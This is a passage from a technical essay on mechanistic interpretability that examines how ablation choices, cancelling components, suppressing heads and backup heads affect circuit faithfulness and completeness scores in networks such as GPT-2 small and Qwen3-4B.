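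Zero ablation has its largest effects outside the circuit in the bracket network, where the median is 0.75 and the highest is 1.00. None of these components has a measurable effect under mean or resample ablation. SIIT does not prevent them from contributing a constant, which would produce this pattern. Even a small constant could be enough, because the task has a numerical answer and a change of 0.05 counts as wrong. Removing a constant contribution of 0.06 would therefore make every answer wrong. The only other numerical task among the 16, the fraction of "x" tokens, has the second-highest effect outside the circuit, at 0.43. None of the 14 classification networks exceeds 0.12. This fits the explanation that small constants are responsible, but that explanation is an inference from the published figures.

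Gupta and colleagues found that most such components with a large effect under zero ablation have small outputs that vary little. They could not explain the role of a few others. They accept that the results may mean their circuits are not entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

In the network that copies its input, at least one circuit component has an effect of 0.00 under both resample and mean ablation, yet zero ablation of any circuit component changes 35% of the answers. The most likely reason is that this component outputs nearly the same value on every input and the network depends on that value, but the zeros may have disrupted later components in some other way. In either case, a researcher who used only resample or mean ablation would have judged a component of the known circuit unimportant.

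In the spam network, the results of the three types of ablation differ in the opposite direction. Components in the circuit have an effect of 1.00 under resample ablation, 0.22 under mean ablation and 0.00 under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues give no reason for this, but a simple hypothetical network reproduces all three figures. It outputs "spam" when a margin is positive. For a spam keyword, the MLP in the circuit adds 3 to the margin, and the token's encoding, which reaches the output directly, adds 1. For any other token, these contributions are −3 and −1. If 22% of the tokens are spam keywords, the MLP's average output is 0.22 × 3 − 0.78 × 3 = −1.68.

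| MLP output | Margin for a spam keyword | Margin for another token | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | −4 | 0% |
| Zero | 1 | −1 | 0% |
| Mean | −0.68 | −2.68 | 22% |
| Resampled from a token of the other kind | −2 | 2 | 100% |

The last row assumes that the source and base always have different correct answers. The published effect of 1.00 suggests that Gupta and colleagues counted only such pairs, because in a network like this one, a source with the same answer would have left the output correct.

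If the real network works this way, its MLP provides most of the margin on every input, but the answer stays correct without it. A researcher who used zero ablation and counted correct answers would have judged the MLP unimportant. Measuring the logit difference would have revealed its contribution, because the margin falls from 4 to 1. The example also shows that resample ablation can do more damage than zero ablation, because it adds a wrong signal. Zero ablation is therefore not simply a stricter version of the other two, even though it deletes more information.

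This probably also explains why the highest effect in the circuit is lower under mean ablation than under resample ablation in all 16 networks. When the average replaces a component that carries the answer, the network tends to fall back on a default answer, which is correct on some inputs. The 33% and 0% for the sports circuit follow the same pattern. For information that varies across the dataset, a high score under resample ablation is therefore stronger evidence than an equally high score under mean ablation, but neither score is evidence about information that stays constant across the dataset.

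### The indirect-object circuit under other choices

Scores for natural networks depend just as strongly on the type of ablation. Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by mean-ablating whole heads, separately at each token position. When Miller and colleagues scored the same circuit with other combinations of ablation choices, some scores were above 100% and others below 0%. They note that such results would have given Wang and colleagues much less confidence in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

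Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score substantially. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads, which leaves every connection between two heads in the circuit working, even those the circuit does not include. Miller and colleagues ablated the excluded connections too and got a median score well above 100% when they kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies. They find this result concerning because this version of the test best represents Wang and colleagues' claim.

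Ablating these additional connections increased the margin in favour of the right name, so on balance they had presumably been reducing it. They therefore mattered, even though a researcher looking only for a high faithfulness score would have no reason to put them back.

Resample ablation gave lower faithfulness scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for heads (p = 0.00001) and not for connections. Ablating at every token position, instead of distinguishing between positions as the circuit does, also consistently lowered the score.

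The score also depended on the size of the reference dataset. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more. A likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of the names in them, so the ablation partly acts like resampling and pushes the network towards wrong names.

The circuit for Python documentation was just as sensitive. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, the circuit scored much better under mean than under resample ablation. Its score also fell when they ablated the token positions it leaves out, which suggests the network does a significant part of the computation at those positions.

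Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all the same choices. Two studies that both report a score of 87% can therefore be measuring different things. For a single circuit, the range of scores across these choices is more informative than any one score. If the score stays high under every reasonable combination of choices, the conclusion that the pruned components are unimportant does not depend on one replacement value. The IOI circuit's score does not stay high under every such combination.

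### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose a way to choose the replacement value without relying on convention. They ask how well the network could have performed without a component, and answer by searching for the constant that does the least damage. Write $M(x)$ for the output of the full network and $M_A(x, a)$ for its output when component $A$ outputs $a$ instead of its usual value. Optimal ablation uses

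$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Loss}\big(M_A(x, a),\ M(x)\big)\big],$$

where the loss measures how far the ablated network's output is from the original, for example by KL divergence. The loss that remains at $a^*$ is the component's importance. Since no formula gives $a^*$ directly, Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve the value step by step with gradient descent.

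Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can give a lower loss than replacing the component with the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use one particular constant, so by definition their loss is at least as high. Resample ablation with an independently chosen source uses many different values, and its loss is the average over those values, which cannot be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson conclude that any loss above this minimum comes from spoofing, because the best constant deletes just as much information about the input.

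For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resample ablation and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. Most of the importance that the older methods assign to a typical component would then be due to spoofing.

The type of ablation also affects how faithful a circuit appears. Li and Janson searched for the best IOI circuits with 1,000 connections under each type. The loss with optimal ablation was 62% lower than with mean ablation, 88% lower than with independent resampling and 32% lower than with resampling from matched prompts.

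They also point to circuits that experts had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the manual one had a 29% lower loss. Under the other types of ablation, even circuits smaller than the manual one had an 84% to 85% lower loss. If the manual circuit contains the right components, a good test should find little room for improvement, and optimal ablation comes closest to this. However, the gap may also be smaller because optimal ablation fits a constant for every ablated component, and these constants could help a poor circuit as well as a good one. Tests on networks with known circuits would be a better way to decide between the two explanations.

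Optimal ablation has a more basic limitation as a test of whether the residue is unimportant. By definition, if a component always outputs $c$, setting $a = c$ reproduces the original network exactly and the loss is zero. The position information in X-Proportion would therefore look just as unimportant as it does under resample ablation.

The proof also implies that, on the same data and with the same loss, a component's importance under optimal ablation is never higher than its importance under zero, mean or independent resample ablation. So if any of these three methods wrongly makes a component look unimportant, optimal ablation does too. In the spam network, zero ablation left every answer correct. If the loss were the share of wrong answers, optimal ablation would have to give the circuit's components an importance of zero, although resample ablation gives them an effect of 1.00.

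Optimal ablation thus helps correct scores that are too low, making researchers less likely to keep a component only because a bad replacement value disrupted the network. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, since every possible value of a component might convey at least weak information. The method does not prevent scores that are too high, and it tests whether the network could work without a component rather than whether the network normally uses it.

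### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue instead that there is no single correct circuit for a set of prompts, because the ablation is part of what defines the task. In X-Proportion, the circuit under zero ablation is correct if the researcher counts working out the positions as part of the task. Otherwise, the circuit under resample ablation is correct. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to include the mechanism that makes the network output a name at all, and mean ablation to those who take that as given and want to know how the network selects between names.

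On this view, pruning the connection in X-Proportion is not an error. The researcher asked how the network's output depends on the tokens, and the answer does not involve how the network represents positions. This is a reasonable defence of the score, and it explains why two careful groups can publish different circuits for the same behaviour. It also gives researchers a reason to state exactly which ablation they used.

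However, accepting this defence means giving up claim (c), which is about the intact network in normal use. The head in X-Proportion uses positions on every input, however the researcher defines the task. If the ablation defines the task, a high score under mean or resample ablation can support only the narrower claim that the network does not need the residue for information that varies within this dataset. The score does not show whether the residue supplies constant information that the network needs.

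The narrower claim is sometimes enough. A researcher asking why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John" can take it for granted that a name comes next. But anyone who deletes the pruned components to save computation would have to add their constant output back by hand, because deletion sets it to zero. Using the circuit to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs is riskier still, since outputs that were constant on the test prompts may vary on new ones, and the circuit would not account for the change.

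A researcher who wants evidence about constants can call a component unimportant only if neither zero nor resample ablation has any effect. In the tables that Gupta and colleagues published, this rule would have kept every circuit component in all 16 networks. Resample ablation alone would have missed at least one circuit component in the network that copies its input, and zero ablation alone would have missed the circuit in the spam network. But in nine networks, the combined rule would also have kept at least one component outside the known circuit. Whether those components are false positives depends on whether a constant that the network needs counts as part of its algorithm.

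## Removed components whose effects cancel

Ablation can remove a component's entire contribution without changing the faithfulness score if another pruned component made an equal and opposite contribution. Suppose a circuit adds 4 to the logit difference, and the pruned components include P, which adds 3, and N, which subtracts 3. If contributions are additive and ablation sets them to zero, ablating P and N together leaves the logit difference unchanged.

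| Run | Circuit | P | N | Logit difference | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 | |
| P and N ablated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| Only P ablated | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 25% |
| Only N ablated | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 175% |
| Input where N is inactive, full network | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | |
| Same input, P and N ablated | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 57% |

Claim (a), that ablating the whole residue leaves the average output unchanged, is true for prompts on which both components are active. Claim (b) is false, because ablating P alone removes three quarters of the logit difference, an effect that can't be predicted from the circuit. Claim (c) is also false if the network receives inputs on which N is inactive, because P then supplies 3 of the 7 points of logit difference. If no such inputs exist, these runs don't show whether (c) is true.

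A few test inputs on which N is inactive would barely lower the score. If N is inactive on 10% of the prompts, the full network averages 4.3 and the circuit averages 4, so the circuit recovers 93%. On the other 90%, the circuit matches the full network exactly, and its KL score would also be perfect if P and N cancel for every token the network could output.

Whether a pruning method removes the pair depends on how it searches. ACDC tries one deletion at a time, and deleting either component alone would cause a large change, so it would probably keep both. A method that trains a mask over all components at once can switch off P and N together without reducing faithfulness.

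### A pair that the standard criteria cannot place

In a post from the 2023–24 ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, Niels and Iván built a similar case to test faithfulness, completeness and minimality, the three criteria that Wang and colleagues had proposed for circuits. Completeness compares the circuit with the full network after ablating the same circuit components in both. A circuit is minimal if, for each of its components, there is some set of other circuit components (possibly empty) after whose removal removing the component changes performance a lot.

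The network has three nodes and adds their outputs. Node A solves the task, node +1 always outputs 1, and node −1 always outputs −1. Niels and Iván assume zero ablation and score performance as 1 when the network works and 0 when it does not.

| Circuit | Performance | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
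| A, −1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |
| +1, −1 | 0 | No | No | No |

Both {A} and {A, +1, −1} meet all three criteria, so the criteria do not determine whether the constant nodes belong in the explanation. The completeness test removes only components in the circuit, so when a researcher tests {A}, the nodes +1 and −1 both stay on in the full network and always add up to zero. The circuit {A, −1} is incomplete, but removing −1 makes it complete. It also counts as minimal, even though it works better without −1.

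The verdict also depends on how the researcher divides up the network. If +1 and −1 form a single node, removing that node never affects performance, and the full network is no longer minimal. Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should calculate minimality for every subset of components, not just single ones. That would treat the pair correctly, but the number of subsets doubles with each added component.

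They also consider a pair that is not perfectly constant and adds a little noise that hurts performance. All three nodes together would still be minimal and complete, although A alone performs better. They describe A alone as "more faithful", which fits the everyday sense of the word but not the formula. The formula measures closeness to the full network, so A alone cannot score higher than the full network does.

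The toy case depends on zero ablation, since mean and resample ablation leave constant outputs unchanged. A researcher who used only those two methods would not discover that the network contains a pair of components that must be kept or removed together.

### When the pair is part of the mechanism

In the toy case, leaving out +1 and −1 is reasonable if the goal is to explain what the network computes. They add up to zero on every input and no other component uses them, so the network would give the same answers without them. Someone who edits the network still needs to know about them, because changing +1 alone would make every answer wrong.

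A cancelling pair is harder to dismiss as unimportant if its two contributions depend on the input. In the network for $3x + 2$ that passes IIT but not SIIT, nodes B ($x + 2$) and C ($-x$) are such a pair. Their $x$ terms cancel only when both nodes take replacement values from the same source input. With a base input of 4, B taken from input 1 and C from input 3, the three nodes output 12, 3 and −3, so the network outputs 12 instead of 14. Using a separate source input for each ablated component would therefore reveal some pairs that the usual single source misses, but not pairs whose contributions are constant.

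B and C still do nothing useful with $x$. A pair clearly belongs to the mechanism if one component corrects the other on certain inputs, if the two cancel only on the test prompts, or if a third component uses the output of one of them. Two components with average effects of +3 and −3 could fit any of these descriptions or none, and the faithfulness score would be the same in each case.

Networks trained with SIIT are poorly suited to measuring how common cancelling pairs are, because the strictness loss penalises any unaligned component that changes the answer when swapped alone. InterpBench's networks are trained this way, so they probably contain fewer cancelling pairs than natural networks do.

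### Components that suppress the answer

Natural networks contain components that work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the right name. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measures a much larger group in three language models with three to four billion parameters. Each prompt lists short sentences with labels, for example "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. The paper measures the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the other label. The logarithms are natural, so a margin of 2 means that the model gives the right label about seven times the probability of the other.

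In Qwen3-4B, about 90 attention heads, called readers, find the labels of matching sentences and copy them towards the output. Another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push the output away from whichever label came last in the prompt. On new prompts, mean-ablating 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74. Mean-ablating the 24 brakes nearly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads.

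The readers give more weight to recent labels, and without the brakes the model is biased toward whichever label came last. The brakes remove this bias, so they are part of how the model uses its examples, even though they reduce the average margin and could look like a defect by that measure alone.

Gao and Gao then tested whether the heads they had named could produce the behaviour alone. They kept the named heads and the late MLP layers, and ablated all other heads at the final position, where the model produces its answer. All heads ran normally at earlier positions, so the test covers only the last step of the computation. The margins below are derived from the differences they report for resample ablation.

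| Heads kept at the final position | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "quil" and "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79-head circuit | 0.27 (49%) | 0.67 (59%) |
| 189-head circuit | 1.44 (262%) | 2.40 (211%) |
| 189 random heads | −0.09 | 0.16 |

They report that the smaller circuit keeps about 60% of the margin for both kinds of label, which is slightly too high for "foo" and "bar". They built the larger circuit by adding 110 heads, both readers and brakes, that mattered when the labels were ordinary words. The larger circuit has a larger margin than the intact model because the heads left out of it suppress the answer on balance. Removing the leftover heads in layers 20–27 raised the margin by 0.40 and 0.99 for the two kinds of label, and removing those in layers 28–35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65.

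Gao and Gao regard the 189-head circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. The comparison with random heads supports the claim that these heads are sufficient for the task. However, the 189-head circuit matches the model less closely than the 79-head circuit does, missing the intact margin on "foo" and "bar" by 0.89 rather than 0.28. The heads outside the larger circuit also change the margin by more than its intact value, so it is hard to call them unimportant.

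A circuit can score close to 100% and still leave the same kind of residue. On another set of prompts, for classifying sentences by topic, language, sentiment or whether they were questions, Gao and Gao kept only the heads they had named before adding these 110. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the circuit's margin was 1.57, compared with 1.62 for the intact model, so it recovered about 97%. Its residue still contained the 110 readers and brakes. Gao and Gao write that those heads barely matter with labels such as "foo" and "bar", but in the table above, adding them raises the margin from 0.27 to 1.44.

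The suppressing heads matter more on other inputs. When the labels are words that fit the sentences, such as "animal" and "food", Qwen3-4B favours the answer implied by the prompt's examples by an average margin of 5.40. When the labels are swapped, so that sentences about animals are labelled "food", the margin is 0.35. Gao and Gao split these margins into a part that follows the examples (2.87) and a part that follows the meaning of the words (2.52). The second part adds to the first when the labels fit and subtracts from it when they are swapped. In the 189-head circuit under mean ablation, the first part rises by 0.97 to 3.84 and the second by 2.8 to 5.32, so the margin with swapped labels would be about −1.5. The circuit that beats the intact model on invented labels would therefore, on average, give the opposite answer to the one the examples imply on these prompts.

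### Why single effects do not add up

The example with P and N assumed that contributions add up, but in Qwen3-4B they often do not. Gao and Gao ablated each head in layers 22 and 23 that was outside their first circuit, one at a time, and added up the changes in margin. With "quil" and "zorp" as labels, the sum was −0.01, which suggests almost perfect cancellation. Ablating the same heads together lowered the margin by 0.36, because removing heads that had improved the margin when ablated alone no longer improved it once the others were gone. Single effects that sum to zero are therefore weak evidence that the components outside a circuit can be removed.

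A small effect from ablating one component is also weak evidence that the component is unimportant. In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating any one of the 288 heads in the upper layers changed the margin by at most 0.12, and for 271 heads the change was at most 0.03. But when Gao and Gao ablated the 24 strongest suppressors together on new prompts, the margin rose by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. A pruning algorithm that applies a threshold to each head separately could discard the whole group.

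The choice of replacement values can also make a circuit appear to outperform the intact model. In an early version of the test, Gao and Gao took replacement values from the next prompt in their dataset, which often contained the same sentences with a different pair of invented labels. Those sentences implied the same answer, so the replacements helped the model. On "foo" and "bar", the 79-head circuit appeared to exceed the intact model's margin by 0.49, but it fell 0.28 short when the prompts were properly matched.

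### Cancellation across prompts

The removed components can also help on some prompts and hurt on others. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, and these components together add 2 on half of the prompts and subtract 2 on the rest. Ablating them leaves a logit difference of 2 on the first half and 6 on the second. The circuit then recovers 50% of the full network's logit difference on half of the prompts and 150% on the rest, which averages to 100%.

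Here it makes no difference whether the researcher averages the logit differences before dividing or calculates a percentage for each prompt and then averages. The order matters when the full network's logit difference varies. With $r(x) = \Delta_C(x)/\Delta_M(x)$ for the share recovered on prompt $x$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_C]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_M]} = \mathbb{E}[r] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, \Delta_M)}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_M]}.$$

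The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the full network has a wide margin, while the average of percentages weights all prompts equally. Miller and colleagues got higher scores from the average of percentages for the indirect-object circuit, so the circuit must tend to recover a larger share on prompts where the full network's margin is small. This fits the extreme outliers they found. Neither formula would show the 50% and 150% in the example above.

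Effects that cancel in an average score would still show up in the spread across individual prompts. In the indirect-object circuit, that spread is wide and partly systematic. Miller and colleagues found higher recovery when the repeated name comes first ("John and Mary", then "John") than when the correct answer comes first ("Mary and John", then "John"). They argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts, because otherwise it may be partly optimised to balance very high scores against very low ones. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

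The spread shows that ablating the pruned heads changed the network's behaviour on at least some prompts. It does not prove that the heads were doing useful work on those prompts, because the replacement values can by themselves push individual answers up or down.

An easy remedy is to measure the size of the deviation on each prompt and average that:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta_C(x) - \Delta_M(x)|\,\big]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_M(x)]}.$$

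For the residue that adds or subtracts 2, this measure gives 2/4, or 50%, where an exact match would give zero. It also penalises a circuit for failing to reproduce random noise, which may not matter to a researcher who wants to explain only the average. That objection is fair if the deviations are noise. But a component with no net effect on the test prompts could instead be a rule for exceptions that matters a great deal on another distribution, and the average is the same in either case.

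However, measuring deviations prompt by prompt does not detect P and N. Their effects cancel within each prompt, so every deviation is zero, and only separating the pair reveals them.

### The same error in causal scrubbing

Researchers first described cancellation across prompts in detail for causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of a network. A researcher states what each part of the network depends on. The method then replaces everything that should not matter under that explanation with values from other inputs, and checks whether the average loss stays the same. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried the method on small computations they had written themselves, so they knew which explanations were false.

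In one example, the input is two bits and the right answer is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. The network instead always outputs the first bit. Under a false explanation, only the second bit matters, so causal scrubbing keeps the second bit and draws the first at random.

| Input | Right answer | Network's output | Error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
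| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average error does not change, so the false explanation receives a perfect score even though scrubbing has randomised the only thing the network uses. A researcher could likewise prune the whole mechanism and report 100% of the original performance.

This network does no better than guessing, so Scheurer and colleagues added an example of a network that does. It is meant to add up a list of numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. According to the false explanation, the last number does not matter. When scrubbing replaces 1 with −1, the answer drops by 2 and becomes correct. When it replaces −1 with 1, the error grows to 4. Each case occurs a quarter of the time, and otherwise nothing changes. The average error is therefore 2 both before and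 after scrubbing, compared with 6 for random labels.

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly, because ablation can then improve its performance on some inputs. If the loss is already zero on every input, ablation cannot lower it. But logit differences have no upper limit, so ablation can widen the margin on one prompt and narrow it on another even if the network answers every prompt correctly.

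Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at the loss on individual inputs, which researchers at Redwood had already started to do. Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original ones also reveals the error in both examples. Scrubbing changes the output in half of the cases, by an average of 0.5 in the network with two bits and 1 in the network that adds numbers. Scheurer and colleagues did not say how common such errors are in trained networks. Later results for the indirect-object circuit show large differences between prompts in a trained network, although they come from a faithfulness test, which is less strict than causal scrubbing.

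### Cancellation in attribution scores

Cancellation can also mislead a researcher before any ablation takes place. Ablating every component of a large model separately is expensive, so many pruning methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes when a component's output changes slightly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied the most common estimate, attribution patching. For a component with output $a(x)$ on the prompt and $a(x')$ on a reference prompt, the estimated effect of swapping in the reference value is

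$$\hat{I} = \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the behaviour, for example through the probability of the right answer. Two forward runs and one backward run give estimates for all components on a pair of prompts.

The gradient estimate can be badly wrong when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components have opposite signs. Suppose the true direct effect is −2.00 and the true indirect effect is 1.90, for a total of −0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 5%, as 1.995, the estimated total is −0.005. This is a twentieth of the true size, so the component drops far down the ranking.

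Kramár and colleagues propose a correction called GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer blocked, then averages the absolute values of the results (with a small adjustment for the component's own layer). Suppose a network has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of −2.00, and the corrected estimate is about 0.19. This is nearly twice the true size, but the component is no longer near the bottom of the list, and a researcher can then ablate it to measure the real effect.

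One test for cancellation used Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, with a prompt that asks for the country of Barcelona and a reference prompt about Beijing. For the three neurons that GradDrop rescued most clearly, the ratios of direct effect to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that have a direct effect. The two high ratios are good evidence of cancellation, since the indirect effect must have offset most of the direct one. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so the error in its estimated effect must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect paths that opposed each other.

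GradDrop corrects the estimate of an ablation's effect but doesn't change the ablation itself. If a component's direct and indirect effects cancel exactly, ablating it alone has no net effect, so even a perfect estimate would be zero.

Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. They therefore recommend it mainly for studies of a single pair. For averages over many pairs, attribution patching instead guards against cancellation by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging. A component that adds 2 on half the prompts and subtracts 2 on the others then scores 2 instead of 0. However, Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution by averaging first and taking the absolute value afterwards, which gives zero for this component. A researcher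 who used the estimates to shortlist components and then tested them with real ablations would therefore discard it.

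## Removed backup components and what the completeness test finds

Ablating a component may also have little effect because another component takes over its function. Wang and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. They ablated all three together to check whether they had missed any similar heads. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

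They added the eight strongest of these backup components to their circuit. Before the ablation, only four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, while two copied both names equally and two favoured the wrong name. A researcher who looked only at the faithfulness score would have had little reason to include any of them, since the name movers perform the task whenever they are not ablated.

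### The completeness test

To detect missing backups, Wang and colleagues use their completeness test. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full network and $C$ the circuit. The circuit is complete if the gap

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of $C$. The first term comes from a run with both $K$ and the residue ablated, and the second from a run with only $K$ ablated. If the residue contains a backup for $K$, the full network keeps working and the circuit does not.

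Niels and Iván illustrate this with a task that has two parts. Component A does the first part. B1 does the second and also inhibits B2, which takes over if B1 is ablated. The score $F$ is 1 if the network does both parts, 0.5 if it does one and 0 if it does neither. A researcher who keeps A and B1 and prunes B2 gets these results:

| Ablated subset K | Left in the circuit | F(C without K) | Left in the full network | F(M without K) | Gap |
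|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, B1 | 1 | A, B1, B2 | 1 | 0 |
| A | B1 | 0.5 | B1, B2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B1 | A | 0.5 | A, B2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and B1 | Nothing | 0 | B2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top row is the ordinary faithfulness test, and the circuit passes it perfectly. The backup shows up only when the researcher ablates B1.

The circuit {A, B2} also has perfect faithfulness, even though the researcher has pruned B1. Ablating the residue switches off B1, which releases B2 to produce the right answer. Claim (c), that the residue plays no part in the algorithm, is false because the intact network uses B1 on every input. The completeness test rejects this circuit too, but its four gaps are the same as those in the table. The test therefore shows that each circuit lacks an alternative, but not which circuit matches the normal computation.

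### Results for the indirect-object circuit

A circuit of 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues could test only a few. They chose $K$ at random, as a whole class of heads (such as all the name movers), or by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads gave small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the greedy search found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full network's logit difference. For those subsets, the circuit is a very poor predictor of what the network does after the same ablation, so claim (b) is false. The subsets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not explain why removing them had such large effects.

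They also tested a simpler circuit without the backups and without the heads that suppress the right answer. Its average logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full network's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it is the better circuit by faithfulness alone. However, ablating random subsets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete, because this hurt the circuit's performance much more than the full network's.

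The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits. So adding the backups fixed the failures a researcher would think to look for, such as the one caused by removing all the name movers, but not the worst failures.

### Why pruning keeps only one of several alternatives

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that pruning methods systematically drop alternatives. They describe a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, which differ in how a component depends on its inputs. An AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums inputs that each contribute separately.

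They built a one-layer transformer by hand to demonstrate the difference. Its two heads, A1 and A2, each output 1, except in the ADDER version, where A2 outputs 1.5. If $x$ is the sum of the two outputs, the next component computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ for AND, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ for OR and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for ADDER, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

A researcher can look for the inputs by ablating one head in the working network, or by restoring one head in a corrupted network where both are off.

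| Gate | Both on | Only A1 on | Only A2 on | Both off | Ablating one head | Restoring one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Output changes, so both heads are visible | No change, so neither is visible |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No change, so neither is visible | Output changes, so both heads are visible |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Output changes, so both heads are visible | Output changes, so both heads are visible |

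Most pruning methods start from the working network, where each input of an OR gate looks unimportant. ACDC makes each harmless deletion permanent, so it deletes whichever of the heads A1 and A2 it tries first and then keeps the other. A method that trains a mask also keeps only one head, since a second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Methods that estimate effects from gradients leave every other connection running while they assess each one, so they can miss both heads. Chen and colleagues observed all of these outcomes in the hand-built network.

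The smallest circuit with perfect faithfulness therefore contains only one input of each OR gate. The more strongly a method favours small circuits, the more likely it is to prune the other inputs, and doing so does not lower the faithfulness score.

Chen and colleagues combined both searches to find all three kinds of gate. They tried this with three pruning methods on GPT-2 small, using three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. They measured completeness by ablating the circuit and running the rest of the network, which should be unable to do the task if the circuit is complete. Ablating a circuit found by the combined search did noticeably more damage than ablating one of equal size found by the usual search.

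Faithfulness scores were similar for the two kinds of circuit, except with the gradient method, where the combined search did better. Chen and colleagues regard this similarity as a limitation because it makes the advantage of their circuits hard to demonstrate. It also helps show what can be inferred about the residue from a high score, since circuits whose residue still performed more of the task scored about as well as circuits whose residue performed less.

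The gates found in the indirect-object circuit are also consistent with what the heads do. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. But the classification is approximate because it depends on the sizes of the two circuits being compared. If one is much larger, many ADDER connections are misclassified.

B1 and B2 also differ from a simple OR gate because B1 inhibits B2. If a researcher corrupts the network with values from another input, B1 may stay active, carry the wrong information and keep inhibiting B2. Restoring B2 would then change nothing, so the combined search could still miss this kind of backup.

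### Searching for backups with Conditional Co-Ablation

A more direct approach is to ablate the components that normally do the work and then measure what has become important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. On their prompts the intact network had a logit difference of 2.57, and ablating the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified reduced it as follows:

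| Ablated heads | Sum of the drops when ablated one at a time | Drop when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks fairly unimportant while the other is running, but together they account for half of the logit difference, almost twice the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are undetectable in the intact network if the researcher examines components one at a time. Suppose the output is

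$$z = q + (1-q)\,b,$$

where $q$ is 1 when the primary components are running and 0 when they are ablated, and $b$ is 1 when the backup is running. In the intact network, $q = 1$ and the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero. Both results are the same for a component that has no connection to the output at all. Once $q = 0$, ablating the backup lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating the unconnected component still does nothing. A node effect of zero therefore cannot distinguish a perfectly inactive backup from an irrelevant component.

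Their method uses this contrast. The researcher supplies a set of primary components $S$, and every other component $u$ gets the score

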